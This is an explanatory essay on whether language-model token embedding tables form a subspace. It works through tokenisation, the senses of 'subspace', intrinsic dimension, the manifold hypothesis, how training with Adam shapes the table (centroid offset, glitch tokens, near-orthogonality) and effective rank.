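# Do token embeddings in language models form a subspace or a scattered set of points?

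## What is a token embedding table, and what could it mean to call it a subspace?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Neural networks operate on numbers, so the text must first be converted into numbers. A tokeniser splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which are often words or fragments of words. The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers learned in training. The token embedding table is the matrix that stores one such vector for every token in the vocabulary.

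Researchers routinely call the vectors in this table a "space" or a "subspace" and ask about its dimension, curvature or smoothness. The table itself is a finite list of points, which has no curvature and no dimension above zero. These questions can still make sense because researchers use "subspace" for several different objects, some of which have a rich geometry. Much of the apparent disagreement in the literature disappears once it is clear which object each claim is about.

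### How text becomes tokens

The usual way to build a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding (BPE). Gage published it in 1994 as a way to compress files, and Sennrich and colleagues adapted it to language in 2016. BPE starts with single characters or bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a sample of text, makes that pair a new symbol, and repeats.

*Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) works through a small example with the sample string abcababc and a starting vocabulary of a, b and c. The pair ab occurs three times, bc twice, and ca and ba once each. So ab becomes a token, and the string shrinks from eight symbols to five: ab, c, ab, ab, c. The most frequent pair is then ab followed by c, which occurs twice. Merging it gives abc, ab, abc. No pair repeats, so the procedure stops with five tokens in the vocabulary: a, b, c, ab and abc. A designer can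 also stop early. Stopping after one merge gives a vocabulary of four tokens (a, b, c and ab), which is the running example below.

On real text, the starting vocabulary has at most a few hundred symbols and the merges run into the tens of thousands, by which point most common words are single tokens. Most current open models use either a version of BPE that starts from raw bytes or the SentencePiece tokeniser library, with single bytes as a fallback for characters missing from the vocabulary. Vocabularies have grown from about 50,000 tokens in OpenAI's GPT-2 to 128,000 in Meta's Llama 3 and 262,000 in Google's Gemma 3. A larger vocabulary splits the same text into fewer tokens but needs a larger embedding table.

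This procedure finishes before the model's training starts, so the number of tokens is already fixed by then. The tokens are only labels, and Baptista and colleagues number them from 1 upwards, pointing out that this loses nothing. Token 17 is no closer to token 18 than to token 40,000, so any notion of distance between tokens has to come from the table.

### From tokens to vectors

Write V for the number of tokens and d for the length of each vector. The embedding table is then a matrix with V rows and d columns, and looking up a token returns its row. For the four-token vocabulary, suppose that d is 2 and that training has produced these rows:

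| Token | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 |
| c | −1 | 0 |
| ab | 0 | −1 |

Looking up a token's row is mathematically equivalent to multiplying the token's one-hot vector by the table. The one-hot vector has V entries, all zero except for a 1 at the token's position in the vocabulary. For ab it is (0, 0, 0, 1), and multiplying it by the table gives 0·(1, 0) + 0·(0, 1) + 0·(−1, 0) + 1·(0, −1) = (0, −1), which is the row for ab. In practice, the software fetches the row directly.

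The multiplication works for any weights. The weights (½, ½, 0, 0) give (½, ½), which is halfway between the embeddings of a and b but is not the embedding of any token. The tokeniser never supplies such weights, but a researcher can. Although the tokeniser created ab by merging a and b, the row for ab has no built-in connection to the rows for a and b. Any relation between the three vectors comes from training.

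Real tables are much bigger. Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024), in *The structure of the token space for large language models*, list 50,257 tokens and 768 columns for GPT-2, which makes about 38.6 million numbers. For Llemma-7B, an open model trained for mathematics, they list 32,016 tokens and 4,096 columns, or about 131 million numbers. The width is the designer's choice and does not follow from the vocabulary: the blog post *Mapping the semantic void* describes GPT-J, an open model that uses the same 50,257 tokens as GPT-2 and gives each of them 4,096 coordinates. (Some writers turn the matrix on its side and give each token a column. Nothing depends on this.)

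### Where the vectors go next

The model looks up each token's embedding and uses it as the starting vector at that position in the text. It keeps one vector of length d per position throughout its layers, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls these vectors the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them, so at any depth the residual stream is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Some models, including GPT-2, also add a position vector to the embedding before the first layer.

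The residual stream has no preferred axes, at least in the simplified transformers that Elhage and colleagues analyse. If you rotate every vector in it and rotate the matrices that act on it to match, the model behaves identically. So the individual coordinates of an embedding mean little, but how the vectors lie relative to one another can matter. This is one reason to ask geometric questions about embeddings.

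After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a second matrix, the unembedding, to get one score per token, and converts the scores into probabilities. Elhage and colleagues warn against reading the unembedding as the inverse of the embedding. They consider a model with no layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. The best such a model can do is predict which token tends to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack", whereas a matrix that inverted the embedding would make it predict "Barack" again.

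Some models reuse the embedding table as the unembedding, in which case the two are called "tied". The score for a token is then the dot product of the final vector with the token's row in the table, so the model uses the same set of points for input and output. The 2023 post *LLM Basics* gives GPT-2 as an example and adds that later models have tended to learn the two matrices separately. Tying limits a model with no layers because a dot product does not depend on order, so "Barack" after "Obama" would get the same score as "Obama" after "Barack". In a real model, the layers can break this symmetry.

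Many authors use "embedding" for any vector in the residual stream, and commercial services sell "embeddings" of whole sentences or documents. Those vectors depend on context, so there is no fixed list of them. This report is about the embedding table, where each token has one vector whatever text it appears in. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025), which compares these tables across models, also describes them as the start of the residual stream.

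### The linear reading

In linear algebra, a subspace is a set of vectors that contains the zero vector, the sum of any two of its members, and every multiple of each member. The rows of the four-token table do not form a subspace. Rows a and b add up to (1, 1), which is not the row of any token, including ab. Rows a and c add up to the zero vector, which is also not in the table.

An embedding table is a finite set of vectors, so it cannot be a linear subspace whatever values it contains, unless every token has the same embedding, the zero vector. A subspace is closed under scaling, so one that contains a non-zero vector v also contains 2v, 3v, 4v and so on, and is therefore infinite.

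The span of a table is the set of all weighted sums of its rows, and it is always a linear subspace. In the example, the span is the whole plane, because any point (x, y) equals x times row a plus y times row b. A claim that token embeddings occupy a linear subspace of a certain dimension is about either the span or a smaller linear space that passes close to most of the vectors. Robinson and colleagues note that older methods, which obtain word vectors by factorising a matrix, rely on an assumption of the second kind.

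However, the span is a coarse description. Rows a and b already span the plane, so adding c and ab doesn't change the span, and neither would adding a million more points in the plane, in any pattern. The span of a real table can have at most d dimensions, and with 65 tokens per column in GPT-2 and nearly 8 in Llemma-7B, there are easily enough vectors to reach that limit. If they do reach it, the span is the entire d-dimensional space and gives no information about how the tokens are arranged in it.

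### The topological reading, and why a finite set has dimension zero

In topology, "subspace" has a much looser meaning. Any subset of a space is a topological subspace if it inherits the surrounding space's notion of nearness, with no closure condition. The token vectors therefore form a topological subspace, but this statement is uninformative because it would be true of any other collection of vectors.

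Under the inherited notion of nearness, every point in a finite set is isolated. There is a smallest distance between any two distinct points, and a ball of radius half that distance around a point contains no other member of the set. In the example, the closest tokens are √2 apart, so a ball of radius 0.7 around any of them contains no other token. Because every point is isolated, any one-to-one matching between two finite sets is continuous in both directions. Topologists call such a matching a "homeomorphism" and consider the two spaces the same. The topology of a finite set therefore depends only on how many points it has. If no two tokens share a row, the GPT-2 and GPT-J tables are topologically identical, although one sits in 768 dimensions and the other in 4,096. A table of random numbers with 50,257 distinct rows would be topologically identical to both.

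The same goes for its dimension. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, make the argument precise with a quantity called pointwise dimension. Spread one unit of probability over the set, and let μ(B(x, r)) be the share of it that falls inside a ball of radius r around the point x. The pointwise dimension at x is the limit of

log μ(B(x, r)) / log r

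as r shrinks to zero. To see why this deserves the name, suppose that the share grows like C·r^k for some constant C. Along a line, doubling the radius doubles the share, so k is 1. On a flat surface it quadruples the share, so k is 2. The ratio becomes (log C + k·log r) / log r, and since log r runs off to minus infinity while log C stays put, the limit is k.

In a finite set, once r is smaller than the distance from x to its nearest neighbour, the ball contains only x, and its share of the probability stays at a fixed positive number c as r shrinks. The numerator is then the constant log c while the denominator still goes to minus infinity, so the ratio goes to zero. With the four example tokens at equal weight, c is ¼, and the ratio is 0.60 at a radius of 0.1, 0.20 at 0.001 and 0.10 at one millionth. If the probability were instead spread evenly around a circle through the four points,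 the ratios at those radii would be 1.50, 1.17 and 1.08, approaching 1.

The limit is zero for any number of tokens, any table width and any weighting of the tokens, such as by how often they occur. Schulte and Rügamer prove the same for the Hausdorff dimension, an older definition based on covering a set with ever smaller pieces. They also extend the result to the vectors in the deeper layers, which a later section discusses.

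The argument is correct, but it only describes the limit as the radius shrinks to zero, and the ratio approaches that limit slowly. For GPT-2, with 50,257 equally weighted tokens, the ratio at a radius of one millionth is still 0.78. Published estimates of local dimension are made far from the limit, by counting the tokens within balls large enough to hold many neighbours, so they can be 5 or 500 without contradicting the argument. Robinson and colleagues can likewise describe some tokens as isolated and others as not, because by "isolated" they mean that a token has unusually few others around it at the distances they examine.

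### The region that a model can use

A transformer's layers accept any vector with d entries, whether or not it is a row of the table. One can therefore also study the set of vectors for which the model's output still makes sense, which is quite different from the table itself.

Researchers seem to disagree about whether interpolating between token embeddings makes sense. Baptista and colleagues say that tokens are given positions in Euclidean space to allow interpolation between them. Schulte and Rügamer say that such interpolation is not meaningful, since words and fragments of words are discrete by nature. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (Marro, Evangelista and colleagues, 2025) defines the "space of valid embeddings" as the finite set of rows in the embedding table, but reports that in Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral and several other models, a vector between two tokens has a meaning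 distinct from that of either token.

I think these are mostly three separate claims, and that they can all be true.

Any two vectors have a midpoint, and the mathematical formulation requires only that. It is a fact about English that no word lies midway between "cat" and "dog". What a trained model outputs when given the midpoint of their vectors has to be tested by experiment, because neither arithmetic nor linguistics settles it in advance.

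Some of this region's geometry can be worked out without experiments. The layers compute continuous functions, so a small enough change to a token's vector, in any direction, changes the output probabilities only slightly. If the model handles a token sensibly, it also handles every vector in some small ball around that token's vector, and a ball has all d dimensions. The region of usable vectors is therefore d-dimensional near every well-trained token, even though the set of tokens itself has dimension zero. It remains an open question whether these balls are tiny and separate or merge into a larger region that connects the tokens.

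The region of vectors that produce sensible outputs also has an inevitably vague boundary, because it depends on the surrounding text and on how strange an output can be and still count as sensible. The region depends on the whole model, too. If the trained layers were replaced with random ones, the region would disappear even though the token embeddings stayed the same.

### The support hypothesis

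Most papers that estimate the dimension or curvature of token embeddings use yet another sense of "subspace". *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (Robinson, Dey and Kushner, 2025) compares the tokens to "a finite sample drawn from a distribution supported on a topological subspace". The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of places where its samples can fall. On this view, the rows of the table are data, and the aim is to study the continuous set they came from. We call this the support hypothesis.

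The most popular candidate for such a set is a manifold, which looks like ordinary flat space of one fixed dimension near every point. A circle is a one-dimensional manifold because a short enough piece of it is a slightly bent line segment, and the surface of a sphere is a two-dimensional one. A figure of eight is not a manifold because no piece around the crossing looks like a segment, however short. A manifold with boundary is a looser notion that also allows edges, such as the rim of a disc. The "manifold hypothesis" in machine learning is that data with many coordinates tend to lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension.

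By this definition, the token set is itself a manifold of dimension zero, since each isolated point looks like zero-dimensional flat space. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) argue in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* that the tokens of four language models do not form a manifold, so their claim must be about the support of the distribution the tokens are sampled from. They state in the appendix that the continuous model of the data is "only implicit" in a language model and that the tokens are a sample from it.

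The work on structured prompts depends on the hypothesis just as much. It aims to recover a model's token subspace, up to homeomorphism, from the model's responses alone. If that subspace were just the set of tokens, the task would be trivial, because any procedure that gives different tokens different coordinates would succeed. The theorem behind the method is substantive because it concerns a continuous manifold that contains the tokens, and the responses preserve the topology of that manifold.

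Which continuous set, though? The four example tokens lie on the circle of radius 1 around the origin, and the circle is a natural guess. It is far from the only one. Describe a curve by its distance from the origin in each direction θ, and let that distance be 1 + c·sin²(2θ). In the four directions where the tokens lie, the sine is zero and the distance is 1, whatever the value of c. Each c above −1 therefore gives a different smooth closed curve through all four tokens, and the circle is merely the case where c is zero. Other sets contain the tokens as well:

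| Set that contains the four tokens | Dimension | Manifold? |
|---|---|---|
| The tokens alone | 0 | Yes, trivially |
| The circle | 1 | Yes |
| Any other curve in the family | 1 | Yes |
| Two line segments, from a to c and from b to ab | 1 | No, because they cross at the origin |
| The filled disc | 2 | With boundary |
| The whole plane, which is the span | 2 | Yes |

If the table had a third column of zeros, the tokens would all lie in a plane, but a curve through them could leave that plane between one token and the next. A support therefore need not lie within the span of the tokens.

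The same difficulty arises with more than four points. A smooth curve that never crosses itself can pass through all 50,257 rows of the GPT-2 table. In that sense the tokens of every model lie on a one-dimensional manifold, and no table could count as evidence against the manifold hypothesis. But the curve would have to bend very sharply to hit every point, so Robinson and colleagues test for a manifold with a given reach. The reach of a set is the largest distance within which every surrounding point has a single nearest point on the set. The circle has reach 1, because its centre is equally far from every point on it. Sharp bends reduce the reach. In the family above, the curve with c = 1 bends at each token as tightly as a circle of radius 1/7, so its reach is at most 1/7.

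Once we set a minimum reach, a table can be evidence against some supports. Forbidding any bend tighter than a circle of radius one half rules out most of the curves through the four tokens. Estimating dimension also requires an assumption about density. Robinson and colleagues use the number of tokens in a ball as a stand-in for its volume, which they note is reasonable if the tokens are spread roughly evenly over the support. Both assumptions are respectable, and statisticians make similar ones whenever they draw a smooth curve through scattered measurements. But they come from outside the table, and someone who chose a different minimum reach, or expected tokens to cluster, could interpret the same rows differently.

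The vocabulary is complete, so we cannot settle the question by collecting more tokens, as we would with ordinary data. We can build a larger vocabulary, and *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) used BPE to build 81 nested ones, from 256 tokens to just over a million. But a model with a larger vocabulary has to learn a new table, and the old tokens may not keep their positions in it. Tokens are also not random samples, because BPE picks them by a fixed rule, in order of frequency.

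A defender of the support hypothesis has a fair reply to the argument from finiteness. Digital images are also finite in number, since each has finitely many pixels with finitely many possible values, yet hardly anyone objects to treating them as samples from something continuous. Schulte and Rügamer recognize this problem and argue instead that pixels are a technical approximation to light, which varies continuously, while a token represents only a word or a piece of one, with no such continuum behind it. One could dispute this claim about language by pointing to shades of meaning, or to models that respond sensibly to vectors between token embeddings, and the rows of the table are compatible with either view.

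## How does training arrange the vectors, and do they fill the space?

Before training, each token's vector in the embedding table points in a random direction, so "cat" is no closer to "cats" than to "parliament". Training then adjusts the vectors in a very large number of small steps. The rules for these updates are simple, and they explain much of what researchers find in trained tables. They also show that some features that look like meaningful geometry come from the optimiser, or from high dimensions alone.

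### Which rows move at each step

At each training step, the model predicts every next token in a batch of text. The loss at one position is −log p_t, where t is the token that came next and p_t is the probability the model gave it. The gradient of the loss with respect to a vector points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the optimiser moves the vector slightly in the opposite direction.

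In a model with separate input and output embedding tables, a token's input embedding is used only where that token occurs in the input. The gradient for its row is the sum of the gradients at those positions, or zero if there are none. In the batch c, a, b, a, row a gets two contributions, rows b and c get one each, and row ab gets none. In *Ember*, Shah (2026) calculates that if a token makes up a share f of the text and its contributions average to a vector m, the expected gradient for its row is f·m. In Shah's measurements, the squared size of a row's gradient correlates with the token's frequency at 0.976.

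Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, removes most of the differences between rows that would arise because some tokens are many thousands of times more common than others. It divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients. If the gradient and its typical size are both proportional to the token's frequency, the frequency cancels out. This may be part of the reason that vector lengths vary so little. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compares lengths with estimated frequencies in four open models. In Qwen3.8-27B, the median length rises from 0.78 to 1.11 as tokens become about 30,000 times more common, then dips to 1.05 for the most common tokens.

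The unembedding behaves differently, because every row takes part in every prediction. Write e_i for row i of the unembedding and h for the model's final vector. The score of token i is s_i = e_i·h, and its probability is p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j). The loss is therefore

−log p_t = −s_t + log Σ exp(s_j).

The derivative of the loss with respect to s_i is p_i − y_i, where y_i is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. Since s_i is the dot product of e_i with h, the gradient for row i is (p_i − y_i)·h. So training moves the correct token's row towards h and moves every other row away from h in proportion to the probability the model gave that row's token.

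Take the four-token table from the previous section as the unembedding, let h be (1, 1), and suppose that c comes next. With a step size of 0.1, the rows move as follows:

| Token | Score | Probability | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.440 | −0.044·h |
| b | 1 | 0.440 | −0.044·h |
| c (came next) | −1 | 0.060 | +0.094·h |
| ab | −1 | 0.060 | −0.006·h |

The shifts add up to zero. They always do under this plain rule, because the probabilities sum to 1 and so do the y_i.

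In a tied model, the same row receives both corrections, one when its token appears in the input and one at every prediction. The prediction corrections dominate early in training, according to *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026), which compares tied and untied training runs of the open model OLMo-1B. A tied embedding table is mainly an unembedding that the model also uses for input, since after a linear alignment it has an average cosine similarity of 0.719 with the untied run's unembedding and 0.525 with its embedding table. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

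Both designs are current. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 as untied.

### Tokens that hardly ever occur

Developers often build the vocabulary from different text than they train the model on, so some tokens occur rarely or never in training. If one appears in a prompt, the model may fail to repeat it or may produce nonsense, so researchers call these "glitch tokens". The best known is SolidGoldMagikarp, a username that became a single token in the GPT-2 vocabulary.

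In an untied embedding table, a row whose token never occurs in training keeps its random starting value, unless the developer uses weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step and may move the row towards zero. In an unembedding or a tied table, such a token is never the right answer, so the gradient from every prediction pushes its row away from the final vector h. All such rows receive nearly the same pushes, so they should end up pointing in a similar direction, away from the average final vector. The pushes fade as the token's probability approaches zero.

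Zhang and colleagues studied the untied case by comparing the rows of ordinary tokens with rows that no text can select. Qwen3.8-27B has 243 such rows as padding, and their median length is 0.228, against 0.93 for ordinary tokens. The vocabulary also has a token for each of the 256 possible bytes, and 13 of those bytes cannot occur in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding of text. In all four models, the rows for those 13 bytes are far shorter than the rows for the other 115 bytes above the basic ASCII range. Three of the 115 never appeared in the researchers' 540-megabyte sample of text, but their rows had clearly received training.

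Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned the same reasoning into a detector. For untied models, they rank tokens by the length of their embeddings. For tied models, they average the rows of tokens known to be unused and look for others that point the same way. They then take the most suspicious 2% and prompt the model to repeat each one. A token counts as confirmed if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more. Typically between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary fails this test:

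| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 50,257 | 49 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 |

GPT-J reuses GPT-2's tokeniser but was trained on different text, and it has four times as many bad tokens as GPT-2 Medium. GPT-NeoX's developers built its tokeniser from the same collection of text they used to train the model, and almost every token got some use.

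BPE itself creates some of these tokens. When it merges two symbols, it keeps both, even if one hardly ever appears outside the new combination. The GPT-2 vocabulary contains TheNitromeFan, another username, and the fragment TheNitrome. Whenever the full name occurs, the tokeniser uses the longer token, so the fragment's row gets no training from it. Land and Bartolo traced several of the longest under-trained tokens in the code model StarCoder2 to a single document that demonstrates how long a Java variable name can be. *From Where Words Come* (2026) attributes 44% of the under-trained tokens it studied in StarCoder2 to variable names and their parts.

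Any statistic computed over all of a model's tokens therefore includes some rows that reflect little more than their random initial values or an update shared with other rows. These rows are few, but an analysis that looks for unusual points will find them.

### Variants of the same word

A typical vocabulary has separate tokens for "cat", "Cat", "cats" and "cat" with a leading space. If two of them appear in similar contexts, and swapping them would hardly affect the text that follows, the gradients push their embeddings in similar directions. On the output side, the final vectors from which the model predicts them are also similar, though not identical, because a token with a leading space fits after "the" but not after an opening bracket.

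In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) used cosine similarity to find every token's nearest neighbour in the trained embeddings of a range of open models. Some tokens are the nearest neighbour of ten or more others, and these groups consist largely of capitalised or inflected forms of one word. Pairs related only in meaning, such as "cat" and "dog", are less similar. When tokens containing "king" or "woman" are excluded, the classic word-vector sum king − man + woman only brings "queen" into the top 40 results. *Kronecker Embeddings* finds the same clustering by spelling in both tied and untied models among the six it examines.

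Tokens have similar rows in the table when they are used in similar ways, and spelling matters mostly because words with similar spelling tend to have similar uses. TheNitrome and TheNitromeFan share ten letters, but there is no reason to expect their rows to be close, because one of the two tokens hardly ever occurs.

### Why the whole cloud sits off-centre

Random starting vectors average out to almost zero, but in many trained tables the average, or centroid, is far from zero. *Mapping the semantic void* found that GPT-J's embeddings have lengths of about 2 and that their centroid lies 1.718 from the origin. Most tokens are about 1 from the centroid. These numbers are consistent, because the average squared length of a set of vectors equals the squared length of the centroid plus the average squared distance from it, and 1.718² + 1² ≈ 3.95, which is close to 2².

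The offset makes the angles between token vectors much smaller. The average dot product between two rows is the squared length of the centroid, so two random GPT-J tokens have a cosine similarity of about 2.95/3.95, or 0.75, which corresponds to an angle of about 42 degrees at the origin. If the vectors are measured from the centroid instead, they are on average at right angles.

Gao and colleagues described this bunching in 2019 and called it the "representation degeneration problem". They and others proposed changes to training to spread the vectors out. In 2021, Biś and colleagues showed that most of the effect is a single shift shared by all tokens, and that subtracting the centroid leaves a cloud with almost no preferred direction. They explained the shift by saying that the rows have a "common enemy". At every step, the output gradient derived above moves one row towards h and all the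 others away from it.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, pointed out a gap in this explanation. Under plain gradient descent, the shifts sum to zero, as in the worked example, so the centroid cannot move, however many rows move away from h. Adam can move the centroid because it divides each row's steps by the square root of a quantity roughly proportional to the token's frequency. A token that is 100 times rarer moves 10 times as far for the same gradient. If ab were that rare in the example, it would move by −0.060·h instead of −0.006·h. The shifts would no longer cancel, so the centroid would move by about −0.013·h. Because the final vectors have a non-zero average, these small movements accumulate over training.

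To test this, they trained models with a variant called Coupled Adam, which scales all tokens' steps by the same vocabulary-wide average. In tied models with 125 million parameters trained with ordinary Adam, the centroid's length was 67% of the average embedding length after 5 billion training tokens, 75% after 10 billion and 82% after 20 billion. With Coupled Adam, it never exceeded 3%. In their largest run, with 2.6 billion parameters and 210 billion training tokens, Coupled Adam reduced the figure from 41% to 14% and left the loss almost unchanged (2.131 against 2.129). With a quarter as much text, Coupled Adam did slightly worse than Adam, with a loss of 2.273 against 2.257. A model can evidently do without most of the offset, so the offset is unlikely to represent something like "being a word".

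The same mechanism explains why rare tokens have shorter embeddings in some models and longer ones in others. They are slightly shorter in Qwen3.8-27B but longer in the Stollenwerks' ordinary Adam runs, where the correlation between length and frequency lies between −0.41 and −0.66. Coupled Adam makes the correlation strongly positive. In a tied table trained with Adam, the rows for rare tokens have moved furthest along the shared direction. GPT-2 has a tied table, and *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) finds that many of its longest unembedding vectors belong to rare tokens, including glitch tokens.

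GPT-J fits this explanation less well. It is an untied model, so the output gradients act on a different matrix from the one examined in *Mapping the semantic void*. The post also reports that some tokens are as close as 0.06 to the centroid, and *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) recounts that glitch tokens were first discovered partly because they clustered there. If these tokens never occurred in training, their own gradients cannot have moved their rows, so something must have added the same vector to every row. A bias term in the embedding layer that someone later folded into the table would explain this, but this is a guess.

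### Why the tokens lie in a thin shell

About 500 of GPT-J's 50,257 tokens are more than 1.1 from the centroid and about 1,000 are less than 0.9 from it, so more than 95% lie in a shell between those distances. This doesn't by itself show that training has placed the tokens on the surface of a sphere.

However, random points also lie at nearly the same distance from their centroid. Suppose each of d coordinates varies independently around the centroid with standard deviation s. The squared distance from the centroid is then a sum of d independent terms, so its relative variation shrinks as d grows. The distance is close to s·√d, with a relative spread of about 1/√(2d). For d = 4,096 that is 1.1%, so about 95% of the points lie within 2.2% of the typical distance. A reader of *Mapping the semantic void* showed this in the comments with 10,000 random points in 1,000 dimensions, and the post's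 author accepted the argument. The centroid isn't special, because the same points also form a shell around the origin or any other fixed point.

The untouched rows of Qwen3.8-27B are a good check on the formula. For a matrix with 5,120 columns, the formula predicts that the 99th percentile of row lengths is 2.3% above the median. Zhang and colleagues report a 99th percentile of 0.233 and a median of 0.2277, which also differ by 2.3%.

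GPT-J's shell is surprisingly thick by this standard. A band must extend nearly 10% either side, instead of 2.2%, to hold 95% of the tokens, so training has produced a thicker shell than randomness would have. This could be because tokens have moved different distances from the centroid, or because the cloud is wider in some directions than in others.

### Near-orthogonality

Randomness also explains why most token vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another in many models. The cosine similarity of two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.016 when d is 4,096. At most d vectors can all be exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular.

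Guha measured the cosine similarity between pairs of tokens in 45 open models and summarised each model by the mean plus two standard deviations. This figure is below 0.1 in 31 models and above 0.2 in the other 14. Nearly all of the 14 are tied, as are a few of the 31. The last column below gives the value for random vectors of the same dimension d, which is 2/√d.

| Model | Tied? | Columns (d) | Guha's figure | Random vectors |
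|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Yes | 3,072 | 0.999 | 0.036 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Yes | 2,048 | 0.282 | 0.044 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Yes | 1,152 | 0.202 | 0.059 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Yes | 5,376 | 0.074 | 0.027 |
| Qwen3 32B | No | 5,120 | 0.073 | 0.028 |
| Llama 3 8B | No | 4,096 | 0.059 | 0.031 |

Guha interprets the low figures as a sign that models keep directions apart to avoid interference, and uses them to estimate how many features a model could represent (a later section discusses this idea, known as superposition). However, the random column suggests that training did not create the near-orthogonality, because the embedding table was closer to orthogonal at the start. Guha also suggests that wider models may favour stricter separation, because their figures are lower. But the figure for random vectors also falls with width, and faster. TinyLlama, with 2,048 columns, has a figure of 0.063,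 which is 1.4 times the random value. Llama 3.1 405B, with 16,384 columns, has a figure of 0.048, which is 3.1 times the random value.

Guha measures angles from the origin and reports that the average similarity in the high group is typically between 0.1 and 0.9. A shared offset produces averages well above zero, so these tables may be just as close to orthogonal as the others once the centroid is subtracted, as in the GPT-J calculation above. If so, the two groups differ mostly in the size of their offset. That would fit the Adam explanation, since tied tables are the ones that receive the output gradients.

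### Rank and effective rank

The embedding table has enough rows to span all d dimensions, and it almost certainly does while its entries are still random. Training could in principle reduce the span to fewer dimensions. The standard way to check is to compute the table's singular values, σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ … ≥ σ_d. Each σ_k corresponds to one of d perpendicular directions, and σ_k² is the sum of the squares of all the tokens' coordinates in that direction. The dimension of the span, called the rank, is the number of nonzero singular values.

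In every model that the Stollenwerks trained with ordinary Adam, the smallest singular value of the embedding table is between 0.3% and 1.2% of the largest. Because it is not zero, the vectors in each table span the entire space. They still fill it very sparsely, since 768 coordinates allow 2^768 combinations of plus and minus signs and 50,257 tokens can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

Rank treats a direction with a tiny singular value the same as one with a huge value. Effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli introduced in 2007, takes the sizes into account. In the form that *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) gives, one divides each singular value by their total to get shares q_k, and computes

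effective rank = exp(−Σ q_k log q_k).

If n singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is n. The four-token table has two singular values, both √2, so its effective rank is 2. Shrinking its second column to a tenth gives the tokens (1, 0), (0, 0.1), (−1, 0) and (0, −0.1). The singular values' shares of their sum become 10/11 and 1/11, and the effective rank falls to 1.36, although the rank is still 2.

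Published effective ranks are not always directly comparable. Some papers, including *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), use shares of variance, which correspond to squared singular values. By that method, the shrunken table has an effective rank of 1.06. An offset shared by all the tokens also affects the result. Adding (10, 0) to every row of the original four-token table moves the tokens without changing their arrangement, but reduces the effective rank from 2 to 1.27.

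In a large table, these choices can change the effective rank more than a hundredfold. For example, a hypothetical cloud like GPT-J's could have its centroid 1.718 from the origin and its tokens about 1 from the centroid, scattered equally in all 4,096 directions. Its effective rank would be about 3,700 when computed from singular values and about 14 when computed from variances. Subtracting the centroid would raise both to about 4,096.

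Real embedding tables vary more in some directions than in others, but the variation isn't confined to a few directions. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) finds that between 10 and 30 singular values stand out in GPT-2's centred table, while the rest form a slowly declining bulk that closely matches a random-matrix prediction. The match is less striking than it sounds, because the prediction uses a covariance estimated from the same table. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, plot the singular values of several language models' tables and report a steep drop, with effective ranks considerably below the number of columns. Some of that drop may come from the offset, which on its own produces one very large singular value in an uncentred table.

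### Does a low effective rank mean a low-dimensional surface?

Deng and colleagues conclude from the steep drop in the spectrum that "the semantic manifold of LLMs is inherently low-dimensional". They use this to argue that the vectors in latent reasoning, where a model reasons without writing out tokens, should be weighted sums of token embeddings. But a steep drop does not imply that the manifold is low-dimensional, nor does a low-dimensional manifold imply a steep drop.

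A steep spectrum can come from a cloud that has all d dimensions. If each singular value is half the one before, the effective rank is about 4, whether the table has 40 columns or 4,000. But a random cloud with this spectrum is a solid ellipsoid, long in a few directions and very thin in the others, and no lower-dimensional surface contains it. The spectrum can't show whether the thin directions matter to the model, because the model can multiply a small difference by a large weight. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) explains a steep spectrum without a lower-dimensional surface, by deriving it from token frequencies. Under its assumptions, the k-th largest variance falls off as a power of k, as does the frequency of the k-th most common token.

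Low rank also does not guarantee that the vectors form a manifold of any dimension. Points along a figure of eight have an effective rank of at most 2, but a figure of eight is not a manifold.

Conversely, a flat spectrum is compatible with a one-dimensional curve. Consider the closed curve in 768 dimensions with coordinates

(cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, …, cos 384θ, sin 384θ),

and place 50,257 points on it at equal steps of θ. Their centroid is the origin, and every point is exactly √384 from it, so they lie in an infinitely thin shell. All 768 singular values are equal, so the effective rank is 768, the highest possible. The cosine similarity between two of the points averages almost zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√768, the same as for random vectors. The curve is not even especially contorted: it nowhere bends more tightly than a circle with about three quarters of the shell's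 radius.

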